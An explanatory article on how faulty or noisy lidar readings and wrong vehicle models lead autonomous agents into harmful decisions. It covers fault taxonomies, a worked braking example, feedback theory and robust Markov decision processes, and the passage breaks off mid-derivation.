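# Faulty and noisy sensors in autonomous decision making and the danger to people

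## What a sensor fault is and how an agent depends on its readings

A sensor fault is a condition that makes a sensor report something other than what is there. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and aircraft autopilots all act on sensor readings. A computer turns measurements from a laser scanner, camera, radar or pressure probe into commands to brake, steer or climb, without a person approving each step. A wrong measurement can therefore lead to a harmful command even when the software works as designed. A car may fail to brake if its scanner misses a pedestrian, or stop in front of a lorry on a motorway if the scanner reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

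Every sensor has some normal error, which designers allow for. A "sensor fault" is any larger error, whether it comes from a broken part or from something external such as mud, ice or fog. In safety standards, "fault" means only a defect inside the equipment.

### From the state of the world to the next action

Researchers use the word "agent" for any system that repeatedly takes in readings and chooses actions without a person deciding each one. At each moment the world is in some true state *s*, such as the positions and speeds of a car and of everyone near it. The sensors turn part of that state into an observation *o*. A policy π, a rule that is often a trained neural network, maps the observation to an action *a* = π(*o*). The action, together with whatever everyone else does, produces the next state *s′*, and the process repeats, often ten or more times a second.

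The policy has no direct access to *s* in this loop. Mistakes also carry over from one turn to the next. If one bad reading makes a robot roll a metre too far, it has a metre less to stop in, even if the next reading is perfect.

The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, and reinforcement learning (RL) searches for one by trial and error.

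In a simple example, a cart that carries boxes down a warehouse aisle has three possible states: the aisle is clear, a person stands ahead, or the cart has hit someone. At each step it can roll or wait. Rolling without a collision earns a reward of 1, waiting earns 0, and a collision earns −100. When the aisle is clear, someone walks into it in one step out of ten. If someone is already there and the cart waits, they leave half the time. If the cart rolls at them instead, it hits them with probability 0.8, and they jump aside with probability 0.2. Rolling towards a person therefore has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 1 = −79.8, compared with 0 for waiting. The best policy is to roll when the aisle is clear and wait when it is not.

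A plain MDP assumes that the policy receives the true state, but a real cart has only its scanner's readings. If a smear on the scanner's window hides the person in the aisle, the reading is "clear" and the cart moves. Moving is wrong with a person there, but an engineer who checked the policy line by line would find no mistake, because moving is the right response to a "clear" reading. To describe this case, theorists add to the MDP the probability of each observation in each true state. A sensor fault changes those probabilities for the worse.

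### How lidar measures distance and why it goes wrong

Lidar, short for "light detection and ranging", measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The unit sends out a short pulse, the pulse bounces off a surface, and a photodetector catches the echo. The light has travelled out and back, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light:

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which makes each nanosecond of delay worth about 15 centimetres of distance. An echo from a wall 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If the clock is off by 10 nanoseconds, the wall moves by a metre and a half. (Some lidars send a continuous beam and measure a shift in frequency instead.)

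One pulse measures the distance in one known direction, which gives one point in space. A scanner sweeps many beams around and collects the points in a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a Velodyne scanner on a research car with 128 beams, a horizontal step of 0.2 degrees, ten frames a second and a maximum range of 300 metres. Each beam covers 1,800 directions per frame, so the scanner takes 230,400 measurements per frame, or about 2.3 million a second.

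Many of the laser pulses normally never come back, because open sky reflects nothing. A missing point may therefore mean that the space is empty, that the surface is too dark to reflect enough light, or that the laser has failed. If the software treats every missing echo as empty space, the vehicle may drive into something the sensor did not detect.

Fog weakens a lidar's light on the way out and again on the way back. In a common approximation, which Possenti and colleagues use to imitate fog in software, fog multiplies the strength of an echo from distance *r* by exp(−2σ*r*), where σ measures the fog's density. Visibility, the distance at which a person can still make things out, is 3.912/σ, so an echo from half that distance keeps only about 2 per cent of its clear-air strength. With visibility of 100 metres, that is the echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away. Possenti and colleagues use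 these formulas to grade the severity of the imitation fog and warn against using them to predict how far a real lidar can detect things. Fog also produces false points where there is no solid object, because droplets close to the scanner reflect light straight back.

Rain and snow have similar effects. *STARNet* (Darabi, Tayebati and colleagues, 2023) lists objects that go missing because raindrops absorb the signal, and "ghost" readings from light that has bounced off more than one surface. The literature search for *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) found that precipitation was the limitation researchers reported most often. The search was done in March 2019, when about 95 per cent of lidars on the market used light of 905 nanometres. More expensive units at 1,550 nanometres performed better in rain.

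Mud or ice on part of a lidar's window creates a blind patch that turns with the vehicle. Everything behind the patch disappears from the point cloud, while the rest stays sharp. An aging laser diode instead reduces the sensor's range, because it emits less light and faint echoes from distant or dark surfaces drop below what the detector can register. Nearby objects still look normal, so a quick check in the garage may show nothing wrong.

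Pulses from another vehicle's lidar can add false points to a lidar's readings. A simple receiver times any suitable pulse that reaches it, so another lidar's pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after its own pulse left produces the same reading as an obstacle 15 metres away. Engineers call this crosstalk or interference. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* points out that the risk grows with the number of lidars in traffic.

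### Fault, error, failure, and the limits of a healthy sensor

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines "fault", "error" and "failure" for the car industry in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). The standard belongs to the ISO 26262 series, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. In its definitions, as used by Possenti and colleagues, a fault is an abnormal condition that could make a component, or the system it belongs to, fail. An error is a discrepancy between a measured, observed or computed value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour caused by a fault.

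A lidar's timing circuit might age (the fault) and cause the lidar to report a wall at 33 metres when it is 30 metres away (the error). The emergency brake, relying on that reading, would then not stop the car before it reached the wall (the failure).

The chain can also stop early. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025), a paper on protecting computer memory, describes a circuit that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, but has one input stuck at 0. The fault is always present, but nobody would notice it until both inputs should be 1 and the output is wrong. A dead lidar beam that points at the sky is similar. *ISO 26262 Part 1* (2023), an online copy of the 2018 vocabulary, defines a "safe fault" as one that does not significantly raise the probability of violating a safety goal.

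The term "fault" doesn't fit the effects of fog well, since a lidar in fog may be in working order. ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, covers such cases. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), it deals with risk from "functional insufficiencies" and does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes these insufficiencies as either incomplete requirements or limits of the technology. For sensors, the relevant kind is a limit of the technology, which the standard calls a "performance insufficiency". Its examples include a sensor's limited range. An insufficiency does no harm until a "triggering condition" in the surroundings activates it. In an example from ISO (2022), an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, although no component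 is broken. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign on that road caused the mistake.

So in ISO's terms, a diode that has lost half its power has a fault, while a new diode that cannot reach through fog has a performance insufficiency. The two categories can overlap. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults built in by design, and Possenti and colleagues note that a sensor whose calibration slips with age may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) criticized the draft of ISO 21448 for referring to performance limitations without clearly defining performance. The 2022 edition defines "performance insufficiency", but ISO already lists that edition as due for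 revision.

A design team needs to know whether a laser has failed or fog is blocking it, because the two call for different analyses. The difference matters little to a pedestrian, whom the vehicle can miss in either case. This is a good reason to use "sensor fault" broadly, to cover both, as most research on machine perception does.

### The forms a wrong reading can take

Very different causes can produce the same wrong number, so it helps to describe the number first and then ask about its cause. In the table, *d* is the true distance to an object and *z* is the distance in the reading. Most of the lidar examples come from Possenti and colleagues.

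| Form | What happens to the reading | Example in a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | *z* scatters at random around *d* | An overheating unit or a worn photodetector blurs surfaces |
| Bias | *z* = *d* plus a constant | A calibration error places every surface 30 cm too far away |
| Drift | *z* = *d* plus an offset that grows | Slow warming pulls the range calibration further and further off |
| Frozen value | *z* repeats an old reading | Stalled electronics send the last good point cloud again and again |
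| Dropout | There is no *z* | A crashed driver program delivers an empty point cloud; mud removes part of one |
| Spurious return | There is a *z* but no object | Another car's laser pulse creates a point in mid-air |

A delayed reading resembles a frozen one, except that the data keep changing while describing the world as it was moments earlier. Possenti and colleagues' software simulates lidar frames that arrive one, two, four or eight frames late, a delay of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames a second.

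Some of these faults are obvious, such as an entirely empty point cloud, which is hard to mistake for a street. A frozen point cloud still looks like a real street but is out of date, and a slowly drifting one shows everything slightly out of place. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual calibration drift especially treacherous because the vehicle keeps running while its sensors gradually fall out of agreement.

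Faults also differ in how long they last, and ISO 26262 distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. A permanent fault, such as a cracked lens or a burnt-out laser, stays until somebody removes or repairs it. A transient fault occurs once and disappears, as when electromagnetic interference flips a single bit in a distance value. An intermittent fault comes and goes. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, gives the standard's explanation that this can happen when a component is about to break down. For example, a connector loosened by vibration could cut the lidar's data on rough roads and restore it on smooth ones. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* likewise describes intermittent faults as frequent early signs of permanent ones. A lidar that dropped out for two seconds last week may therefore deserve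 suspicion even if it has worked ever since.

### Five causes, and 94 ways to imitate them

Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano propose a taxonomy that sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by root cause. Earlier schemes classify faults differently. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for instance, has eight models of lidar faults, four "active" ones that start with damage inside the unit and four "passive" ones that come from outside.

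Hardware faults are physical wear and damage, such as fading laser diodes, less sensitive detectors and worn bearings in a rotating scanner. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, for example from weather, dirt on the window or other vehicles' lidars. Wet asphalt can also cause them, because it absorbs the laser light and leaves holes in the point cloud where the road should be. Calibration faults are wrong values for how the sensor measures or where it sits on the vehicle. If a bump tilts the lidar, each point remains accurate relative to the lidar but lands in the wrong place relative to the car. Software faults, in this scheme, occur only in the code inside the sensor or supplied with it. They include lost data packets, wrong time stamps and filters that throw away valid echoes, but not mistakes by the neural network that later interprets the point cloud.

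The fifth category, called synergistic faults, covers combinations of faults. For example, an unsteady scanning mechanism in fog produces shifting blind spots that are hard to tell from the ordinary patchiness of a foggy scene. These combinations are plausible, but they were derived by pairing single faults from the other categories, not from records of failures on the road.

Sorting faults by cause is useful because many vehicles rely on several sensors to compensate for each other's failures. This works when low sun blinds the camera but leaves the radar unaffected. Possenti and colleagues argue that it works less well for software, calibration and combined faults. For instance, a tilted lidar appears to work normally when checked alone, but its object positions don't match the camera's, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which sensor has moved.

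Along with the taxonomy, the group published a toolkit for fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a system and recording how it responds. The toolkit contains 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Eight of the lidar routines imitate hardware faults, ten environmental faults, two calibration faults, four software faults and three combinations. Each lidar routine alters a recorded point cloud by removing points, adding false ones, weakening the echoes or shifting the whole cloud. Faults that vary in strength have four grades, from mild to extreme. The user can apply a fault to a stretch of consecutive frames or make it worsen gradually, as it would with an ageing laser. The toolkit also labels every altered frame with the fault and its severity, so the output can be used to train and test fault detectors.

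The toolkit illustrates sensor faults but does not measure their effect on driving. Its published examples alter a single frame per sensor from Boreas, a set of recorded drives. For three of the lidar pictures, the pattern shown is the one out of 100 random patterns that hid the most distant points, a choice that is openly disclosed and fair for an illustration. The severity grades are not calibrated against real damaged sensors, so "severe" does not correspond to a specific amount of diode wear or mud on a window. The larger limitation is that the drives are recorded. No driving policy responds to the corrupted point cloud, and the next frame stays the same, so the examples leave out how an agent acts on faulty readings and how its actions change what it senses next. To learn whether anybody would be hit, researchers have to inject faults into a complete driving system that steers and brakes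 based on the readings it receives.

### Other ways for an agent to go wrong

A harmful action can also begin with a correct reading. The loop makes it possible to place the main alternatives.

A model error is a wrong assumption, built into the agent or its training, about how the world responds to actions. Suppose the warehouse cart learned its policy in a simulator where people always jump aside. Its scanner correctly detects a person ahead, but the cart keeps moving. In MDP terms, the observation is right but the probabilities of the next state are wrong. A parameter error is a model error in one physical quantity, such as mass, friction or braking power. A cart whose software assumes an empty load bed will brake too late when it carries half a tonne, however good its lidar is. Extra scanners can expose a fault in the first scanner but not a wrong figure for the brakes, because all the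 scanners would correctly give the same reading.

Weight faults occur in the policy itself, the rule that links observations to actions. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, and a flipped bit in memory can change one of them. The policy is then no longer the one the designers tested, although the observation is correct and the model of the world used in training may have been too.

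Worst-case perturbation is a term from theory and from research on attacks. Like a sensor fault, the perturbation enters the loop between state and observation. The analyst fixes a limit on the error, say 20 centimetres on any distance, and looks for the wrong reading within that limit that does the most damage. This need not be the reading with the largest error, because an error of 5 centimetres right at the braking threshold can do more harm than one of 20 centimetres elsewhere. Errors caused by real dirt and fog are not chosen to do the most damage, so a worst-case result gives a bound on the harm but little information about how often to expect it.

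These categories overlap somewhat. If a vehicle's software stores the wrong mounting angle for its lidar, the error is, strictly speaking, in the software. But it puts the point cloud in the wrong place, and Possenti and colleagues classify it as a calibration fault.

The term "anomaly" is broader than all of these. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, define anomalies as observations that deviate considerably from an established idea of normality. They trace them to four sources: faults in other parts of the vehicle, surroundings that a healthy sensor cannot cope with, cyber-attacks, and defects of the sensor itself. Several of these sources can produce the same symptom, so a strange reading alone usually does not identify its cause. Zhao and colleagues treat anomalies as signs of possible safety risk, which is a sensible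 reason to pay attention to them, but an anomaly need not be dangerous. A mattress on the motorway produces a very unusual but correct point cloud, and a single stray point high above the road is an error that changes no decision. It is worse when a dangerous fault produces no anomaly. A frozen point cloud of an empty street looks normal, but somebody may have stepped into the street since it froze.

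## One braking decision with a faulty laser and with a wrong brake model

A single braking decision is simple enough that the harm from each kind of wrong reading can be worked out by hand and compared with the harm from a wrong assumption about the brakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

A small delivery vehicle drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a person standing still in its lane. Its lidar measures the distance to the person ten times a second, so the vehicle covers 1 m between readings. Its whole policy is to brake when the reading falls to 15 m or less. The brakes take effect 0.2 seconds later, and the designers expect them to slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second (5 m/s²). This is firm braking, since *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* defines the emergency phase of automatic braking as starting with a braking demand of at least 4 m/s².

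The distance the vehicle needs is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 m

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) analyses a more general formula that also allows for a moving vehicle ahead and for acceleration during the reaction time. The formula reduces to this sum when the person is stationary and the vehicle keeps a steady speed before braking. If everything works, the vehicle stops 3 m short of the person.

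### Readings that are too long, frozen or scattered

Suppose every reading is 4 m too long. The lidar reads 15 m when the person is really 11 m away. The vehicle rolls 2 m before the brakes engage, which leaves 9 m for a stop that takes 10. Its speed at impact is

√(*v*² − 2*a* × 9) = √(100 − 90) ≈ 3.2 m/s

or about 11 km/h. A bias of 3 m would have used up the margin and hurt nobody, while 5 m gives an impact at 4.5 m/s and 8 m gives one at 7.1 m/s. The first metre beyond the margin does the most damage because each metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, not the same amount of speed, and the last metre before standstill takes off the final 3.2 m/s.

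A bias of 4 m, equivalent to a timing error of about 27 nanoseconds, is very large for a lidar. *Self-Supervised Depth Correction of Lidar Measurements from Map Consistency Loss* (2023) compared lidar measurements of a flat board with those from a surveyor's theodolite. The lidar's error reached about 10 cm, and only when the beam struck the board at a very shallow angle. An error of that size would make no difference here. The example uses 4 m so that the harm is close to that from the weak brakes below.

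If the reading freezes at 30 m, it never falls to 15 m, so the vehicle doesn't brake and hits the person at 10 m/s three seconds later. One common protection is a time limit on old data. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, includes a program that stops the robot if no new sensor data arrive within a set time. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* lists a default of 2 seconds. The example vehicle would cover 20 m in that time and still hit the person at 4.5 m/s. A limit of 0.2 seconds, which the same page uses for a laser scanner in its sample settings, would stop it with 16 m to spare. But according to the Nav2 source code, the program calculates the data's age from its time stamp, so a lidar that keeps sending the same old distance with a fresh time stamp passes the check.

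Random scatter is much less dangerous. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, a vehicle that takes a reading at each whole metre brakes before the 15 m mark in about 18 per cent of approaches, at the mark in 41 per cent and after it in 41 per cent, usually only a metre late. The chance that it has still not braked after the reading at 12 m is about two in a million, because every new reading is another chance to brake. For the same reason, a rule that brakes on any single low reading tends to brake earlier as readings become more frequent. At a hundred readings a second, the vehicle would brake by about the 16 m mark in half of all approaches.

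Braking on a single low reading causes false alarms. If the vehicle followed a van at a steady 18 m, scatter alone would produce a reading of 15 m or less about once every 74 seconds. Requiring two low readings in a row cuts that to about once in 15 hours, but the vehicle travels at least 1 m further while waiting for each extra reading. With accurate readings, the vehicle stops exactly at the person if the rule requires four low readings in a row. If it requires five, the vehicle hits the person at 3.2 m/s, the same speed as with the 4 m bias. Nav2's program avoids the delay by requiring a number of points inside a zone, four by default, which can all come from one sweep of the scanner. The robot would then not stop for an object thin enough to return only three points.

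These odds depend on the errors being independent, but fog or mud spoils many readings in a row. Koopman and colleagues add that even with random errors, there will always be a small chance that a string of bad readings causes a crash. They argue that because a vehicle has to react so quickly, it may be impractical to take enough readings to reduce that chance to the levels required for life-critical systems.

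### What to do with an echo that never comes back

When a laser echo is lost, the software has no distance to compare with 15 m, so somebody has to decide in advance how it should treat the missing reading. If it assumes free space and echoes keep failing to return, the vehicle hits the person at 10 m/s. If it assumes an obstacle, the vehicle stops for the person, but it also stops whenever an echo goes missing on an empty road. If one reading in a thousand went missing at random, these unnecessary stops would happen about every 100 seconds.

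Programmers can make this choice without noticing. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a standard for the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), assigns separate codes to three cases: minus infinity for an object too close to measure, plus infinity for no echo, and "not a number" (NaN) for an invalid reading. Earlier software often reported a missing echo as the sensor's maximum range, which is ambiguous because an object might really be at that distance. But any comparison with NaN is false, so two rules that are equivalent for ordinary numbers can have opposite effects when the reading is invalid. "Brake if the reading is 15 m or less" makes the vehicle drive on, while "drive on only if the reading is more than 15 m" makes it brake.

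The same decision comes up when a robot builds a map. ROS software can mark the cells along a laser beam as free up to the point where the beam hits something. According to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, Nav2 does not use infinite readings for this by default. The ROS Wiki explains that the older ROS navigation software, if set to allow infinite readings, converts them to the laser's maximum range, so a beam with no echo can clear everything in its path. Nav2's default is more cautious, but an obstacle that has moved away may stay on the map if the beams through its old position return nothing.

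In practice, a missing echo can mislead off-road robots. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020), a paper on robots that must avoid drops, describes a lidar driver that could not distinguish a surface beyond the sensor's range from one too close to measure. It also notes that water can absorb the beams and leave a hole in the map. *RAMP* (2022), which presents a navigation system for fast off-road robots, shows a map in which the software wrongly marked rocks on a hilltop as free space because the lidar could not detect them.

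A needless stop can be dangerous when someone is driving close behind, though it seems safer than failing to brake for a person. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has 347 reported incidents of false emergency braking in Daimler trucks on file, 13 of them with injuries. But it closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because of "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). For the example vehicle, a reasonable compromise is to carry the last good reading forward. If the person was 18 m away when the echo vanished, the software can subtract 1 m per missing reading and brake three readings later. This works only for someone the lidar has already detected.

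### A perfect lidar and weak brakes

If every reading is correct but the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle starts to react at a true distance of 15 m and has 13 m left when the brakes engage. It needs 10² / (2 × 3.5) = 14.3 m to stop, so it hits the person at √(100 − 2 × 3.5 × 13) = 3.0 m/s, causing nearly the same harm as with the 4 m bias.

The faulty laser causes a crash by raising the deceleration the vehicle needs, and the wrong brake model causes one by overstating the deceleration available. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the seriousness of a missed object by the steady deceleration the vehicle would need to avoid it. For a stationary object at true distance *d*, this is *v*² / (2(*d* − *vt*)). In the example, a stop from 15 m needs 3.8 m/s². The laser's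 bias delays the decision until the stop needs 5.6 m/s², more than the 5 m/s² available. With weak brakes, the stop still needs 3.8 m/s², but the vehicle has only 3.5 m/s².

Koopman and colleagues list ordinary reasons why a vehicle may brake less well than expected, including overheating, water from a puddle, wear, cold tyres, damaged parts, and ice or other slippery surfaces. Johnson (2026), in *Over 1.1 million GM vehicles, including EVs, are under NHTSA investigation*, reports an inquiry that began with drivers losing brake assist. Some of the error in brake models is deliberate. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, note that current emergency braking systems calculate as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms.

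### Why the weak brakes show and the bias does not

The table covers both stops from the moment the brakes engage. The predicted reading is what the lidar should show if the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the 15 m reading was correct.

| Seconds of braking | Predicted reading (m) | Reading with biased lidar (m) | True distance with biased lidar (m) | Reading with weak brakes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
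| 0 | 13.00 | 13.00 | 9.00 | 13.00 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 8.63 | 4.63 | 8.44 |
| 1.0 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 4.75 |
| 1.37 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 (impact) | 2.60 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | – | – | 0 (impact) |

Engineers call the difference between the predicted and received readings a residual. With weak brakes it grows as 0.75 × *t*², reaching 19 cm after half a second and 75 cm after a second. The agent can compensate if the brakes are able to slow the vehicle harder than they are doing. Suppose they deliver 70 per cent of whatever deceleration the software demands, and the software reacts to the 19 cm gap. By the time a stronger command takes effect, the vehicle is moving at 7.6 m/s with 6.9 m left, and it can just stop in that distance if the software raises its demand from 5 to about 6 m/s².

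The agent can correct its model for the next stop, even if it is too late for this one. With the correct braking figure, it needs 16.3 m to stop, so it should brake at 19.3 m to keep the same margin. *RAGE* (2026) describes this kind of learning in a simulated race car. The car's software started with random values for the tyres' behaviour, which fitted poorly, and improved them during the lap using the car's measured motion.

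With the biased lidar, the residual is zero from start to finish. If *b* is the constant bias, each reading is *z* = *d* + *b*, and subtracting one reading from the next removes *b*:

*z*₂ − *z*₁ = (*d*₂ + *b*) − (*d*₁ + *b*) = *d*₂ − *d*₁

When a person is 11 m and then 10 m away, the lidar reads 15 m and 14 m. Both pairs of distances give a closing speed of 10 m/s, and the error doesn't change any later speed or deceleration calculated from the readings. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of ten readings that are 4 m too long is also 4 m too long. A wheel-speed sensor doesn't help either, because it gives the same closing speed as the lidar and doesn't measure the distance. At impact, the lidar reads 4 m and the vehicle is moving at 3.2 m/s, exactly as the software predicts for a stop with 3 m to spare. Feedback can correct for weak brakes but not for an error in the sensor it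 relies on, which is a special case of a general result in control theory.

Other laser faults are easier to detect than a constant offset. A frozen reading implies that the person is moving away at the vehicle's own speed, which is believable for a van ahead but not for someone standing in the road. If every distance is 10 per cent too long, the calculated closing speed is also 10 per cent too high and does not match the speed measured at the wheels. A constant offset that appears suddenly leaves only a brief trace. Readings of 25 and 24 m are followed by 27 and 26 m, an impossible jump and then normal motion. Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* calls a fault "weakly detectable" when a constant error leaves only such a short pulse in the residual. It notes that this often happens in systems that integrate one quantity to get another,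 as speed is integrated to get distance. If software discards the pulse as a stray reading, no second pulse follows.

### Where the contrast weakens

Evidence that the brakes are weak may come too late to help the person ahead. Friction limits how hard a vehicle can brake, and on a slippery surface 3.5 m/s² may already be the limit. A stronger brake command then won't slow the vehicle any faster, and steering depends on the same grip. Hariharan and colleagues explain that low grip is hard to detect earlier because the usual methods estimate grip from the slip between tyre and road, and a cruising car has almost none. Their machine-learning models separated dry or damp roads from snow or ice during gentle driving, and the better one recognised 92 per cent of the slippery samples. But the test samples could overlap in time with the training samples, and the researchers left out wet roads. They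 also expect detection to take about 3 seconds, during which the example vehicle would travel 30 m. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could apply its brakes occasionally to check them, which would also reveal worn or overheated brakes.

The contrast also assumes a precise lidar. If the readings scatter by 1 m, the speed calculated from two successive readings is typically off by 14 m/s, and the 75 cm gap after one second of weak braking is too small to distinguish from the noise. The size of gap that should raise an alarm therefore has to be determined separately. A gap also does not prove that the brakes are at fault, because a lidar whose bias changed at the right rate during the stop would produce the same readings. Wheel-speed sensors can usually show whether the lidar or the brakes are at fault, unless the wheels have locked.

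An agent can detect the constant bias if it has something to compare the lidar with. If a radar reads 11 m when the lidar reads 15 m, at least one sensor is wrong. The agent may not be able to tell which, but it can act on the shorter distance and accept more needless stops. A landmark at a known distance also works, as the surveyed board did for the much smaller lidar errors. If a map puts a lamp post 20 m ahead and the lidar reads 24 m, the agent can detect the 4 m error before any person is in danger, provided that the vehicle's position on the map doesn't come from the same lidar.

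A larger safety margin protects against both errors without the vehicle having to identify which one it has. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) simulated 12,000 stops from about 108 km/h with varying speed, friction, slope and air resistance. The stopping distances ranged from 44 to 134 m. Braking at the average stopping distance led to a collision in about 47 per cent of cases, and reducing that to 1 per cent took 40 per cent more distance. For the delivery vehicle, 40 per cent of the stopping distance would be a margin of 4.8 m instead of 3 m, which happens to be enough for either the 4 m bias or the weak brakes. But margins for the worst case soon become too large to use. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, two cars travel at 90 km/h and the one in front has good brakes. The safe gap is about 40 m if the car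 behind can also brake well, and 695 m if it is on ice. A margin of a few metres also doesn't help when the reading has frozen at 30 m, because the vehicle never begins to brake.

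## What theory says about wrong readings and wrong models

The delivery vehicle could compensate for weak brakes but not for a biased lidar. Control textbooks treat this difference as a general property of feedback, and the simplest case takes a few lines of algebra to derive.

Suppose a cruise control should hold a vehicle at speed *r*. The speed sensor reports *y* + *n*, where *y* is the true speed and *n* is the sensor's error. The controller multiplies the gap between target and reading by one number, and the engine multiplies the resulting command by another as it turns it into speed. The product of the two numbers is the loop gain *L*. Once the speed has settled,

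*y* = *L* × (*r* − *y* − *n*)

and solving for *y* gives

*y* = *T* × (*r* − *n*), where *T* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a loop gain *L* of 99, *T* is 0.99, so a vehicle with a target of 10 m/s and an accurate sensor settles at 9.9 m/s. If the engine loses 20 per cent of its gain, *L* drops to 79.2 and the vehicle slows by 0.025 m/s, or about 0.25 per cent. If the sensor reads 1 m/s too low instead, the vehicle speeds up by 0.99 m/s. Because the controller closes the gap between the target and the reading, it passes nearly all of the sensor's error on to the true speed.

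Lowering the loop gain, *L*, reduces the effect of sensor errors but increases the effect of changes in the engine. A small percentage change in the engine's gain affects the speed by that percentage multiplied by 1/(1 + *L*), while a sensor error is multiplied by *L*/(1 + *L*), and these two factors always add up to 1. With a loop gain of 1, only half of the sensor's error affects the speed, but a 20 per cent loss of engine gain slows the vehicle by 11 per cent. At that loop gain, the vehicle reaches only half its target speed even with perfect parts.

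This calculation leaves out how a loop responds over time. Designers usually give real loops a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones, which filters out rapid noise but lets a constant bias through. The calculation also leaves out delays, which make a loop with too much gain oscillate, and the physical limits of engines and brakes. It treats every sensor fault as a number added to the reading, but a frozen reading removes the feedback altogether. If the speed reading stuck at 9.5 m/s, this controller would multiply a permanent gap of 0.5 m/s by 99 and demand 49.5 m/s. Finally, the calculation deals with speed, which varies continuously. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake for a person, an error of a few centimetres can change the outcome.

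### Where each disturbance enters the decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) can include yes-or-no choices, chance and delayed consequences. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) proposed describing every disturbance by the part of the MDP that it changes. They were concerned that a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning returns an action in any situation, even one entirely different from its training.

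Haider and colleagues use the example of a driverless warehouse vehicle that has to reach a destination without collisions. They list seven hazards that were absent from training, among them workers in the vehicle's path, a changed layout, malfunctions and noisy sensors. They trace each hazard to one or two of five components: the states, the actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. They expect that isolating a problem will make it easier for designers to detect and handle, but they leave detection and handling to other work.

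The five components don't include the observation, so noisy sensors have to go under a heading meant for something else. If the readings are treated as the states, noise changes the probabilities of moving from one reading to the next, but the process is no longer Markov, because the next reading depends on the true state as well as on the present reading and action. It is cleaner to list the observation separately, as in this table.

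| Disturbance | What changes | What stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes, slippery floor, heavy load | The probability of each next state | The readings |
| Noise, bias, dirt, frozen readings | The observation in each true state | The probability of each next state |
| A flipped bit in a stored weight | The policy | The readings and the probability of each next state |
| New delivery priorities | The rewards | The readings and the probability of each next state |

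### Worst-case transitions and worst-case observations

Both kinds of theory below compare policies by their value, the expected sum of future rewards. A reward *k* steps ahead counts γ^*k* times as much as one now, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A robust MDP replaces each list of transition probabilities with a set of possible lists. For example, the designer may know only that the brakes deliver a deceleration between 3.5 and 5 m/s², and want the policy that does best in the worst case within that range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, point out that this model suits changes in physical parameters such as mass and length, because the agent still observes the true state.

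The usual assumption is that the uncertainty is "(*s*,*a*)-rectangular". This means that each pair of a state *s* and an action *a* has its own set *P*(*s*,*a*) of possible probabilities, and that the worst case in one pair places no restriction on the worst case in any other. The best worst-case value then satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ min over *p* in *P*(*s*,*a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*) × (*R*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)) ]

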